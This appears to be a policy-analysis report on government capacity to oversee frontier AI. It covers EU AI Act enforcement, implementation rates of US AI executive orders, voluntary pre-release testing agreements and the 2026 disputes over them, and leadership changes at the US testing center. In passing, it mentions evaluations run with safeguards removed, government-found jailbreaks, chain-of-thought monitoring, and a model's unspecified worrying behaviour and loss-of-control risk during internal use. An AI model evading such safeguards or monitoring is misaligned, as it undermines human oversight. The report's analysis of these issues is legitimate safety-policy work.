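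On a pessimistic reading, a mandate lets a government appear to be in control when it is not. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. At the time, the high-risk rules would not apply for more than a year, and the Commission's only known enforcement step against model developers was a round of questions. A deeper weakness, according to the open letter, is that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. If the office cannot check those declarations, it could miss a dangerous model even after processing a great deal of paperwork.

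The record so far supports the optimistic reading for the Commission and the pessimistic one for the member states. The Commission was solely responsible for overseeing model developers, and MEPs could question a named commissioner about it. Meeting the national deadline depended on 27 governments, and when too few were ready, the EU postponed the rules they were supposed to enforce. Forecasters assessing a new AI law should therefore ask how many bodies have to act before it works, and who gets the blame if they don't.

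Even for the Commission, the evidence covers only the power that is easiest to use, the information request, which lawyers can write in a few weeks. An evaluation under Article 92 needs people who can design tests, a secure place to run them, and working access to the model, so it is a far better sign of capacity than another request or even a formal investigation. The Hugging Face case gives the Commission a good reason to run an evaluation. If it closes that case after reading only documents, the evidence will favour the pessimists about its capacity.

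## Deadlines in US executive orders and AI laws

Between 2019 and 2026, US presidents and Congress gave federal agencies more than 200 instructions on AI, many of them with deadlines. Researchers could confirm that agencies had carried out 27% of an early group from 2019 and 2020. The figure was 71% for tasks due in the first six months of Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order, but Donald Trump revoked that order less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Agencies' record of meeting deadlines is some evidence of how much attention the White House is paying, but it is a very weak predictor of what will still exist two years later.

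### The instructions of 2019–2020

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it, but any later president can cancel it, whereas a statute binds them until Congress changes it. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examines two orders from Trump's first term and one statute. Order 13859 dealt with AI research, standards and regulation, order 13960 with agencies' own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act with expertise and guidance for agencies. None of them concerned the testing of frontier models, but they help a forecaster see how agencies respond to instructions on AI.

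The researchers counted each separate action a text told officials to take, such as "shall publish" or "shall review". They then searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that someone had done it. They counted work as implemented even if it was finished after its deadline.

| Source | Requirements | Done | Not done | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 (2019) | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
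| Order 13960 (2020) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |

More than half of the requirements, 26 in all, are in the last column. The true implementation rate could be anywhere from 27%, if agencies completed none of these, to 84%, if they completed all of them. Many of these instructions did not require anyone to report, and an official can faithfully "pursue" an objective without leaving evidence that an outsider could find. Forecasters therefore cannot infer from the 27% figure that agencies ignored the other 73% of requirements.

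Deadlines made little difference to the share of tasks confirmed as done. Agencies had verifiably completed seven of the 26 tasks whose deadline had passed (27%) and five of the 19 tasks without a deadline (26%). All seven known failures were among the tasks with deadlines, partly because it is hard to show that an agency has failed to do something it could still do next year. Even so, the deadlines seem to have helped more with identifying failures than with preventing them.

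Although the statute had the strongest legal basis, it had the worst record, with agencies missing all four of its deadlines. One required OMB, the White House's budget office, to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021. OMB issued government-wide guidance on AI use in March 2024, about 29 months late, according to the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

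Lawrence and colleagues also examined the content of the plans for regulating AI that Order 13859 required regulators to publish by May 2021. Eighteen months after that deadline, five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan had done so. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services listed four planned regulatory actions and 11 statutes that let it regulate AI. A tracker that counts completed tasks would give both departments the same score.

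One problem was that nobody had published a list of the agencies that needed a plan. The researchers asked a member of the committee responsible for the list and got no answer. They blame such vague instructions, along with a shortage of technical staff and committed leaders. They cite Bolton, Potter and Thrower's study of 22,000 regulations, which found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads held back even the president's priority rules. If that applies to AI, hiring data should be a better predictor of whether an agency will meet a deadline than the deadline's wording.

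Publicity prompted some agencies to act when the original deadlines had not. Order 13960 required agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI, but 23 of 49 agencies and sub-agencies known to use AI had published none. After researchers released their first results in December 2022, eight agencies posted a list or an explanation. Formal audits worked more slowly. Agencies had implemented only four of GAO's 35 December 2023 recommendations on carrying out AI requirements by July 2025.

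### Order 14110 and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. It contained 150 requirements, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. It specified tasks, deadlines and responsible agencies much more clearly than the earlier orders did.

| Instructions checked | Who checked | Confirmed complete |
|---|---|---|
| Due within 90 days | Stanford HAI | 11 of 21 (52%) |
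| Due within 180 days | Stanford HAI | 49 of 69 (71%) |
| Selected management and hiring tasks due by March 2024 | GAO | 13 of 13 (100%) |

The White House said that agencies had completed all of the first 21 tasks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11, judged eight to be in progress and found no conclusive evidence for two. So most were at least under way, but the White House had substantially overstated how many were complete. It also called the 69 tasks in the second check complete. These were probably all the tasks due by then, since 21 were due in the first 90 days and 48 in the next 90.

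The perfect score comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier report with the same title as the 2025 one. GAO chose requirements with clear expectations, which are easier to meet and to check. But a high score is not unusual for a White House priority. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that agencies had fully completed 49 of the 55 leadership and oversight requirements (89%) in a 2021 cybersecurity order. Three agencies had most of the responsibility for that work.

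Public trackers of order 14110 are least reliable on the tasks that matter most for forecasting oversight of advanced AI, because the government disclosed little about those tasks. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish details of agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, since disclosure could have helped an attacker. The Commerce Department did not reveal what AI developers had told it about their most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry. Stanford HAI could therefore only mark this reporting as "in progress".

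Agencies did all this without much new money. *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (Axios, January 2024) quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who said the White House and Congress had for years neglected "the suffocation of NIST". Agencies had permission to hire more AI experts, but it did not come with funding for their salaries.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. Stanford HAI last updated its tracker in June 2024 and then discontinued it, so there is no final count for the 150 requirements. OMB issued two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI, in March and September 2024, and replaced both in April 2025. The replacements kept some duties, including one for agencies to write policies on generative AI.

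The US center survived, probably because it had staff and money that a new commerce secretary could redirect to his own priorities. A memorandum that the new administration disliked came with no comparable resources.

The older instructions also outlasted order 14110, despite their worse record of meeting deadlines. GAO counted 94 current AI requirements for federal agencies in July 2025, and its sources still included the AI in Government Act and orders 13859 and 13960, which Trump had issued and Biden had left in force. Three orders are a tiny sample, but they give no reason to think that an order is more likely to survive if agencies meet its deadlines in the first six months. To predict whether an order will survive, a forecaster should look at whether the other party objects to it.

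### The Action Plan and the missed deadlines of March 2026

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed executive order 14179, which gave White House officials 180 days to submit an AI action plan, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, one day after the deadline, but the task was only to write a document.

The AI Action Plan contains recommendations for agencies, but nothing in it is legally binding, as IFP points out. The plan therefore can't have a compliance rate in the way an order can. GAO drew its 94 requirements from laws, orders and guidance, and did not include the plan. The plan is better evidence of what the administration wanted from the US center than of what the center would be able to do.

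The administration did set binding deadlines in December 2025, in an order against state AI laws. Three tasks fell due on 11 March 2026, and six weeks later agencies had neither completed nor announced any of them, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026):

- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain how consumer protection law applies to AI models.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
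- Commerce was also to set rules that could cut broadband funding to states with such laws.

One late task can delay another. The Federal Communications Commission was not due to consider a national reporting standard for AI until 90 days after Commerce had identified the state laws. Axios pointed out that agencies had little time to produce novel policies that would have to survive in court. These tasks were among the president's main AI priorities, but strong political backing was not enough to get difficult legal work done in three months.

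### The order of June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the closest of these instructions to the subject of frontier model oversight. It set eight dated tasks:

| Due | Responsible | Task | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise cyber defence of national security systems | Nothing specific |
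| 2 July | Secretary of War | Prioritise cyber defence of the Pentagon's systems | Nothing specific |
| 2 July | Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Issue directives and guidance to protect civilian government systems | Any published directives |
| 2 July | Treasury | Form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws | Whether it exists and who has joined |
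| 2 July | OMB | Decide whether grants can fund AI tools that find flaws | Only a decision that OMB chooses to publish |
| 1 August | Office of Personnel Management | Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | Job adverts and, later, hires |
| 1 August | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for "covered frontier models" | Very little |
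| 1 August | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design a voluntary framework for early access to those models | Whether it is finished |

The administration reported meeting the last deadline, according to a CBS News story of 3 August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not released the text on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

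For most of the other seven tasks, the order makes success hard to define or observe. Two require "appropriate and expeditious action", which almost any activity would satisfy. The model threshold is part of a classified process, though there is indirect evidence that it exists. Developers are supposed to be able to find out through the framework whether a model is "covered", which requires at least a provisional threshold. The White House's September request to withhold models from the UK institute pending American review also suggests that some kind of review was under way. A fair score in early December is therefore one task reported complete and seven unresolved. A conversion rate of 12.5% would be misleading because it would count work that can't be observed as work not done.

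Even full compliance with the order would do little for the US center, because the order gives the testing of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and requires them only to consult NIST, the center's parent agency. Responding to reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its test findings, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) objected to the policy's direction in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. He welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the officials to let the center continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible.

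The agencies in charge may not be ready either. According to IFP, CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after its release in April 2026, although it helps defend the country's critical infrastructure. About seven weeks later, the order made CISA one of three agencies responsible for deciding how to test such models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could put duties like these into law. In late August 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, was still waiting for a markup, the committee session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September markup and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

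The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. If it isn't enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Subramanyam's amendment shows that an incident can quickly change what legislators want a bill to cover, but it is weaker evidence of whether they will pass it. The separate bill to authorize the US center was further ahead, having already passed its committee.

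### What makes a mandate strong

**Legal source and ease of repeal.** A statute is much harder to cancel than an executive order, but agencies don't necessarily obey it sooner, as the AI in Government Act shows. The advantage of a statute is that the duty outlasts the deadline, so OMB still owed its guidance in 2024. Statutes should therefore get a lot of weight in a forecast of what will exist in five years, but little in a forecast for the next six months.

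**A named agency and a defined product** seem to matter most for finishing on time. Agencies did far better on order 14110, which gave named agencies clear tasks, than on orders that left them to work out whether they were covered. The comparison is imperfect, because Biden's White House also pushed harder and publicised the results. The June 2026 order names its agencies, but three of them share its two most important tasks, which makes it harder to tell which is at fault if the work stalls.

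None of the executive orders could appropriate money. The June 2026 order requires agencies to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", so a lack of funds is a legitimate reason for doing less. An agency can usually write a report with its existing staff, but running a testing programme every year requires a budget.

When an agency misses a statutory deadline, people harmed by the delay can sometimes ask a court to order it to act. The June order rules this out by stating that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The consequence for missing an AI deadline has usually been embarrassment, which depends on people outside the agency seeing the failure. Classified tests and an unpublished framework remove most of that pressure. Auditors may not reveal the failures either, since officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet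 GAO for its 2025 review.

By these standards, the June order is a reasonable sign that agencies would take some action within 60 days, but a weak sign that the government will be testing frontier models in 2029. Congress could make testing in 2029 more likely by giving it its own appropriation or requiring it by statute.

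## Agreements to test AI models before release

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has required AI companies to show the government a model before releasing it, and the EU has been able to compel access only since August 2026. Almost all government testing of unreleased models has therefore depended on agreements that companies were free to refuse. These agreements led to more testing than reports in early 2024 suggested they would. But in September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly did not test four new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, although no change to its agreements with either company had been announced.

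### From Bletchley to the first tests

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a wider group of companies and governments agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Neither promise specified a number of days, a model version or a consequence for companies that didn't comply. "Priority" access could have meant access after release but ahead of others.

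Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not let the UK institute test their newest models before launch. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Less than two months later, Anthropic announced that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The April report was accurate about the delay, but a forecaster could reasonably have misread it as a sign that the companies' promises were empty and that access would never come.

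In August 2024 the US center signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The center and its British counterpart then jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in October and December. The first acknowledged test therefore came between seven and eight months after the summit, and joint testing by two governments came about a year after it.

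The American agreements continued after the president who had sought them left office. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that by May 2026 the center had renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The center announced the three new agreements on 5 May, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

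Britain took a broader approach. Its government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. Beaumont says all the memoranda include commitments to work with the institute. A research partnership with Google DeepMind followed in late 2025, covering shared data, joint publications and research on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

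### What access means

The terms that outsiders can see are thin:

| Agreement | Models | Time before release | Safeguards | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | New models | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| US center with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| UK memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
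| US center with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models before and after release | Not public | Often reduced or removed | Not public |
| Trump's order of June 2026 | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not public | Subject to nondisclosure requirements |

A company can formally refuse testing under all of these agreements. If it agrees, the other terms determine how much a tester can learn.

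Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and tests of an early checkpoint may understate the capabilities users will eventually have. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. It never finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. A month later, the institute tested a newer checkpoint. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, but the three successes at Cooling Tower are harder to explain that way.

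A month is a long time at the pace the institute has measured. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

The number of days of access also matters, and the June 2026 order is the only arrangement with a public figure. The White House's published text provides for access of "up to 30 days" before a company gives the model to other trusted partners. Thirty days is the maximum, so a single day would fit the wording. On the other hand, the period ends at the first release to partners, which may come weeks before the public gets the model.

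The order doesn't cover the period when only the company's own staff use a model. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, according to the system card, a document describing the model and its tests. The company announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later. A full 30-day window before the announcement would have opened on 8 March, when Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for 12 days.

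Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release remains necessary but cannot be the main way to control such models. Long-running tasks across a network are hard to reproduce in a short test. Government testers face the same difficulty, usually with less time and fewer people than the company.

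Companies also add safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a thorough evaluation tests the model both with and without them. Testing with safeguards shows how hard they are to defeat and what an ordinary user could get out of the model, but a tester who sees only this version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Removing the safeguards lets testers learn what the model would do for someone who stole it. NIST says that developers frequently give the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use knowledge about weapons that they could not enter into a public chatbot.

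Testers work faster when companies share internal information, because knowing how a safeguard works lets them target its weak points without first searching for them. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the UK institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse. But the UK institute still receives no information about how companies train their leading models, so its testers can't easily tell whether a model solved a hacking problem or reproduced the solution from its training data.

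Publication rules determine who can use a tester's findings. If a report is kept confidential, the company can still fix the flaws it describes, but a hospital can't use it to decide how urgently to update its software, and a forecaster can't use it to count tests. The US center has stopped publishing its findings, so outsiders can't match most of its 40-odd evaluations to particular releases.

### Who had Claude Mythos Preview

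Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was the most serious test so far for governments that had relied on voluntary access.

| Body | Access |
|---|---|
| UK institute | Had the model before 13 April, when it published its results |
| US center | Probably had it, but Anthropic did not name the government bodies it used |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Still without it weeks after the announcement |
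| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Had an offer of access by June |
| EU AI Office | No known access of its own |

Anthropic gave the model to outside groups that included "government organizations", which tested it for cyber risks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported that the UK institute was the only one outside the United States, so the others must have been American. The US center is the most likely candidate, because it already had an agreement with Anthropic.

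The British tests produced specific, useful results. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model had been able to solve before April 2025. In the network simulation, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

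It is less clear whether any government affected the launch. Anthropic says it included the outside results in its overall risk assessment, but it attributes the limited release to what its own tests showed about the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. The government testers may have confirmed a decision the company would have made without them.

An agreement with the US government did not guarantee access for the agencies with the most use for the model. IFP describes access across federal agencies as uneven. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to a meeting at short notice, while CISA did not have access to the model. At least by May, though, the center's agreements let evaluators from elsewhere in government take part in its tests. Forecasters need to know which agency holds an agreement,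 because other agencies may not have access.

The EU was further behind. Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, which supports the Commission's work, but the AI Office had no known access of its own. Pisonero Hernández reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the office, told an MEP that requests for access to models would become binding in August. In June, the Commission could still only ask for access.

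### How voluntary access became in the summer of 2026

An earlier draft of Trump's June order would have required companies to submit to 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump signed a voluntary version on 2 June, after weeks of argument inside the White House. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Within days, OpenAI said it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

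On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign users, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government said there was a risk of a jailbreak, while Anthropic suggested the flaw was narrow. The dispute ended with Anthropic tightening the safeguards and offering the government expanded early access, according to earlier IT Pro coverage linked in the site's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

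OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks after the controls began, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested this. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want such vetting to become the "long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited release. That month, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from both developers.

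The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a critic of the president, but the dates support its argument. The government had already taken one company's flagship products off the market, so that company's rival had good reason to agree to a request. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes the related complaint that officials can suspend a model with little warning under criteria the public has never seen.

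In these episodes, the US government obtained more access, and obtained it faster, than its agreements required, which complicates the usual view that voluntary access is weak. But it did so by using export controls, which were designed for another purpose, and the result depended on how officials chose to use them in a given week. A forecaster can't assess that kind of power by reading an agreement, and it could disappear if a court ruled against it or officials changed their minds.

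The framework that was supposed to make testing before release routine has not made it easier to predict. Talks on next steps were under way in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the text was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two should count as one critic's view.

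Two features of the order limit what the framework can find. Whether a model is "covered" depends only on its hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would not be covered. The director of the National Security Agency also decides whether a model meets a standard that the agency helps to set. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu warns that no outsider would catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, though the extra check would take time.

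### How Britain lost access and regained it

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the UK institute. IT Pro describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations had received the model. Anthropic did not explain its decision. A British government spokesperson responded that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week.

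Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the stated purpose was to make sure US systems were secure first. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official who gave another reason, that "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

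That last claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the US had finished reviewing Astra in time for Britain to test it. The second possibility matters because a request to wait does less harm if the US review is quick, though it amounts to a refusal if the company releases the model as soon as that review ends.

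The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times. For at least one company, the interruption probably lasted closer to six weeks than the 17 days often given, which is the time between newspaper reports on 24 September and 11 October. The request must have come before the first report if it affected the models released on 22 September, and Britain had already missed Mythos 5.1 three weeks before that release.

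After the reversal, OpenAI and Anthropic could again share models with Britain without displeasing the White House, but no report at the time named a model they had shared. The next announcement of a specific model that the institute tested before its release would indicate that sharing had resumed.

A forecaster who had studied only the British agreements would have missed the main risk. The agreements were between the UK government and the companies, but the request came from the US government, which had not signed them. It had influence because the companies are based in the United States. Any other country that relied on American developers for access would face the same risk.

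### What the tests changed

| Release | Government involvement before release | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | UK institute tested its safeguards; US center had early access | OpenAI fixed flaws that both found |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK institute and unnamed government bodies | Results entered Anthropic's risk assessment |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Not known | Export controls after launch; Anthropic then tightened safeguards |
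| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI previewed its plans and the models' abilities to US officials | Limited launch for 12 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, around the start of September 2026 | UK institute tested it | None known |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | US organisations, but not the UK institute | None known |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | White House sought US review first; UK institute reportedly excluded | None known |

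The clearest improvements date from 2025. OpenAI reported that the US center had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. Together, the flaws would have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The center had early access to the product but found these flaws in the released version, which is a good reason for agreements to continue after launch. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its biological safeguards. Anthropic said that one jailbreak found by government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards rather than just block that jailbreak.

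All of these accounts come from the companies, which have no reason to publicise findings they ignored. The accounts are still fairly good evidence that testing leads companies to fix flaws, because they describe specific flaws and the institute's own account is similar.

There is no comparable evidence that a test under one of these agreements has delayed or stopped a release. The two interventions that restricted a model, in June 2026, came from the Commerce Department and the White House. Testers may have informed them, but nobody has published a finding that did. The "none known" entries are also ambiguous, because the tests of GPT-6 Astra may have found nothing serious, or OpenAI may have fixed a problem without disclosing it.

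### The case for voluntary access, and against it

Speed is the best argument for voluntary access. Britain had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, while the EU, which legislated, got the power to demand access only in August 2026 and had not announced an evaluation by early December. In Washington, the president never signed the mandatory version of the June order. A government that insisted on mandatory access would have had no tests during the two years in which models progressed from struggling with beginners' hacking exercises to taking over simulated company networks.

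Cooperation can also give testers information that is harder to require by law than access to a model, such as where engineers think their safeguards are weakest. Companies share such information when they expect help in return. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US center more money and support. A company would be unlikely to do this for a regulator it considered useless or hostile, though a sceptic might answer that developers benefit from a well-funded tester with no power to block their releases.

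The events of September show the main weakness of voluntary access, which is that a company can grant it for one model and withhold it for the next. Testers may also worry about losing access if they criticise a company too sharply. No public case shows a company cutting off a government body in retaliation, but the worry alone could make testers cautious, and outsiders would have no way of seeing that caution.

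Voluntary agreements also cover only the developers that choose to sign them. The US center has announced agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The list does not include Meta, whose models were involved in one of the break-ins of 2026, or the Chinese developers whose open-weight models the center can test only once they are public. The companies that sign first are likely to be those that already test their own models the most, so governments learn most about the developers that need the least checking.

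A legal duty would help most with companies that have no objection to testing but would rather not go first, because it would also bind their competitors. It would have less effect on a developer that chose not to sell its model in Britain.

The newest promises rely less on government testers. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In early December, the White House said that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month to "monitor model safety", and that standards for controlling models and board reviews would follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise to hire auditors is easier to check than most access promises, because on 1 January each company will either have named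 an auditor or not. Whether the audits add to the government's own capacity depends on who chooses the auditors and whether officials see their findings, since the government would learn nothing from an auditor who reports only to the company paying for the work.

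## Leadership changes at the US testing center

An access agreement achieves little unless the people running the testing body are free to use it. Between April and July 2026, the Commerce Department put three people in charge of the US center. All three had strong scientific backgrounds, but one lasted four days, one resigned after three months, and the third was already running the center's parent agency. Meanwhile, White House officials restricted what the center could publish and began taking over management of its senior staff.

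### Who has led the center

| Leader | Background | In charge | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Economic policy adviser in Joe Biden's White House | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after Donald Trump took office |
| Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Four days in April 2026 | The White House reportedly objected to his work for Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | Government science manager, including in Trump's first term | April to July 2026 | Resigned; a Commerce official said the job was always temporary |
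| Arvind Raman (acting) | Mechanical engineer and dean at Purdue University | Since July 2026 | Still acting in November 2026 |

The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have announced a permanent successor to Kelly until April 2026. For most of that time, NIST, the center's parent agency, itself had only an acting director.

Outsiders know less about the senior technical staff. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, became the center's head of AI safety in 2024. In late November 2026, the center's web page listed no leader.

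The center showed several signs of decline in early 2025. Kelly, to whom the software industry had addressed its comments on the center's draft guidelines (SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1*, 2024), had left. Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) describes advocates' protests against the administration's reported plans for NIST. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), observers expected the center to switch from AI safety to speeding up AI, but it went on testing models.

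By 5 May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. Fall had been director for less than two weeks, so nearly all of that work predates him, and much of it was probably done without a permanent director. The center's output seems to have depended much more on its technical staff and its agreements with companies than on who was in charge.

### Four days, then three months

Burns started work on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

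In the Commerce Department's milder account, Burns was still going through the entry process when the department chose Fall instead (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Both accounts could be true, since a new official can spend the first week on paperwork, but only the Post's account includes a reason for the change.

MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* reported that Burns's LinkedIn profile showed he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. According to the Post, the White House removed him once it realised this. If so, the Commerce Department had hired the director of the government's main AI testing body without making sure the White House would accept him, which was an early sign that the two were not working together.

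Fall looked like a much safer political choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, and had held posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office. Just before joining the center, he spent almost four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. When the center announced three new testing agreements on 5 May, he said they would help it "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment". Five weeks later, newspapers reported that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its model reviews.

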